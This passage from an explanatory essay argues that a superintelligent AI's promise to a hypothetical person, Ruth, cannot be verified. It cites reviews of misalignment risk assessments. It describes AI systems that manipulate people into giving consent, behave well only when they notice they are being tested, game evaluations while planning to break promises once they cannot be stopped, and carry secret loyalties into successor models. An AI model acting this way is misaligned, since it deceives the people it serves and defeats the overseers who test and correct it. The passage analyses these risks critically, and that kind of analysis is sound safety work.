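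A consent requirement is especially hard to draft. Ruth would probably want a clause allowing the AI to enter the valley only if she agreed. The United States had similar clauses, but it got around one by dealing with a minority of the Cherokees and another by ignoring missing signatures. A superintelligence might not need either method, because it could probably persuade almost anyone of almost anything. A promise never to act without Ruth's consent would protect her only if the AI had no wish to obtain her consent, or if the promise also limited how the AI could seek it.

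### What anyone can check about an AI's goals now

Before accepting such a guarantee, Ruth would want proof that the AI had the goal its builders described. Nobody can yet provide such proof, even for much weaker systems.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the AI company's August 2026 assessment of the dangers from its own models, argued that severe hidden misalignment, meaning goals seriously at odds with what the developers intended, was very unlikely in the models it covered. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the report for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. They put less weight on the company's safeguards or on how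 it had trained the models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

That reason is useless to Ruth because a singleton is by definition capable enough, so the best evidence for trusting today's models would be missing. The review was also limited to Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

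A model may behave well because it has noticed that it is being tested. Anthropic acknowledged, as a limitation of its own assessment, that this awareness might be more common than it believed. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, wrote that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. She also wrote that when a model scores well on a company's tests, it is hard to tell whether training simply taught it to game them. An AI that intended to break its promise to Ruth once nobody could stop it would have good reason to pass such tests. No one could test it in that situation beforehand, because an AI that testers can still switch off isn't a singleton.

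People might also give the AI a loyalty that Ruth doesn't know about. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warned that a small group could give AI systems secret loyalties, which the systems might then pass on to the models they helped to build. An inspector who found the promise about the valley among the AI's goals would therefore still have to show that the AI had no other goal that could override it.
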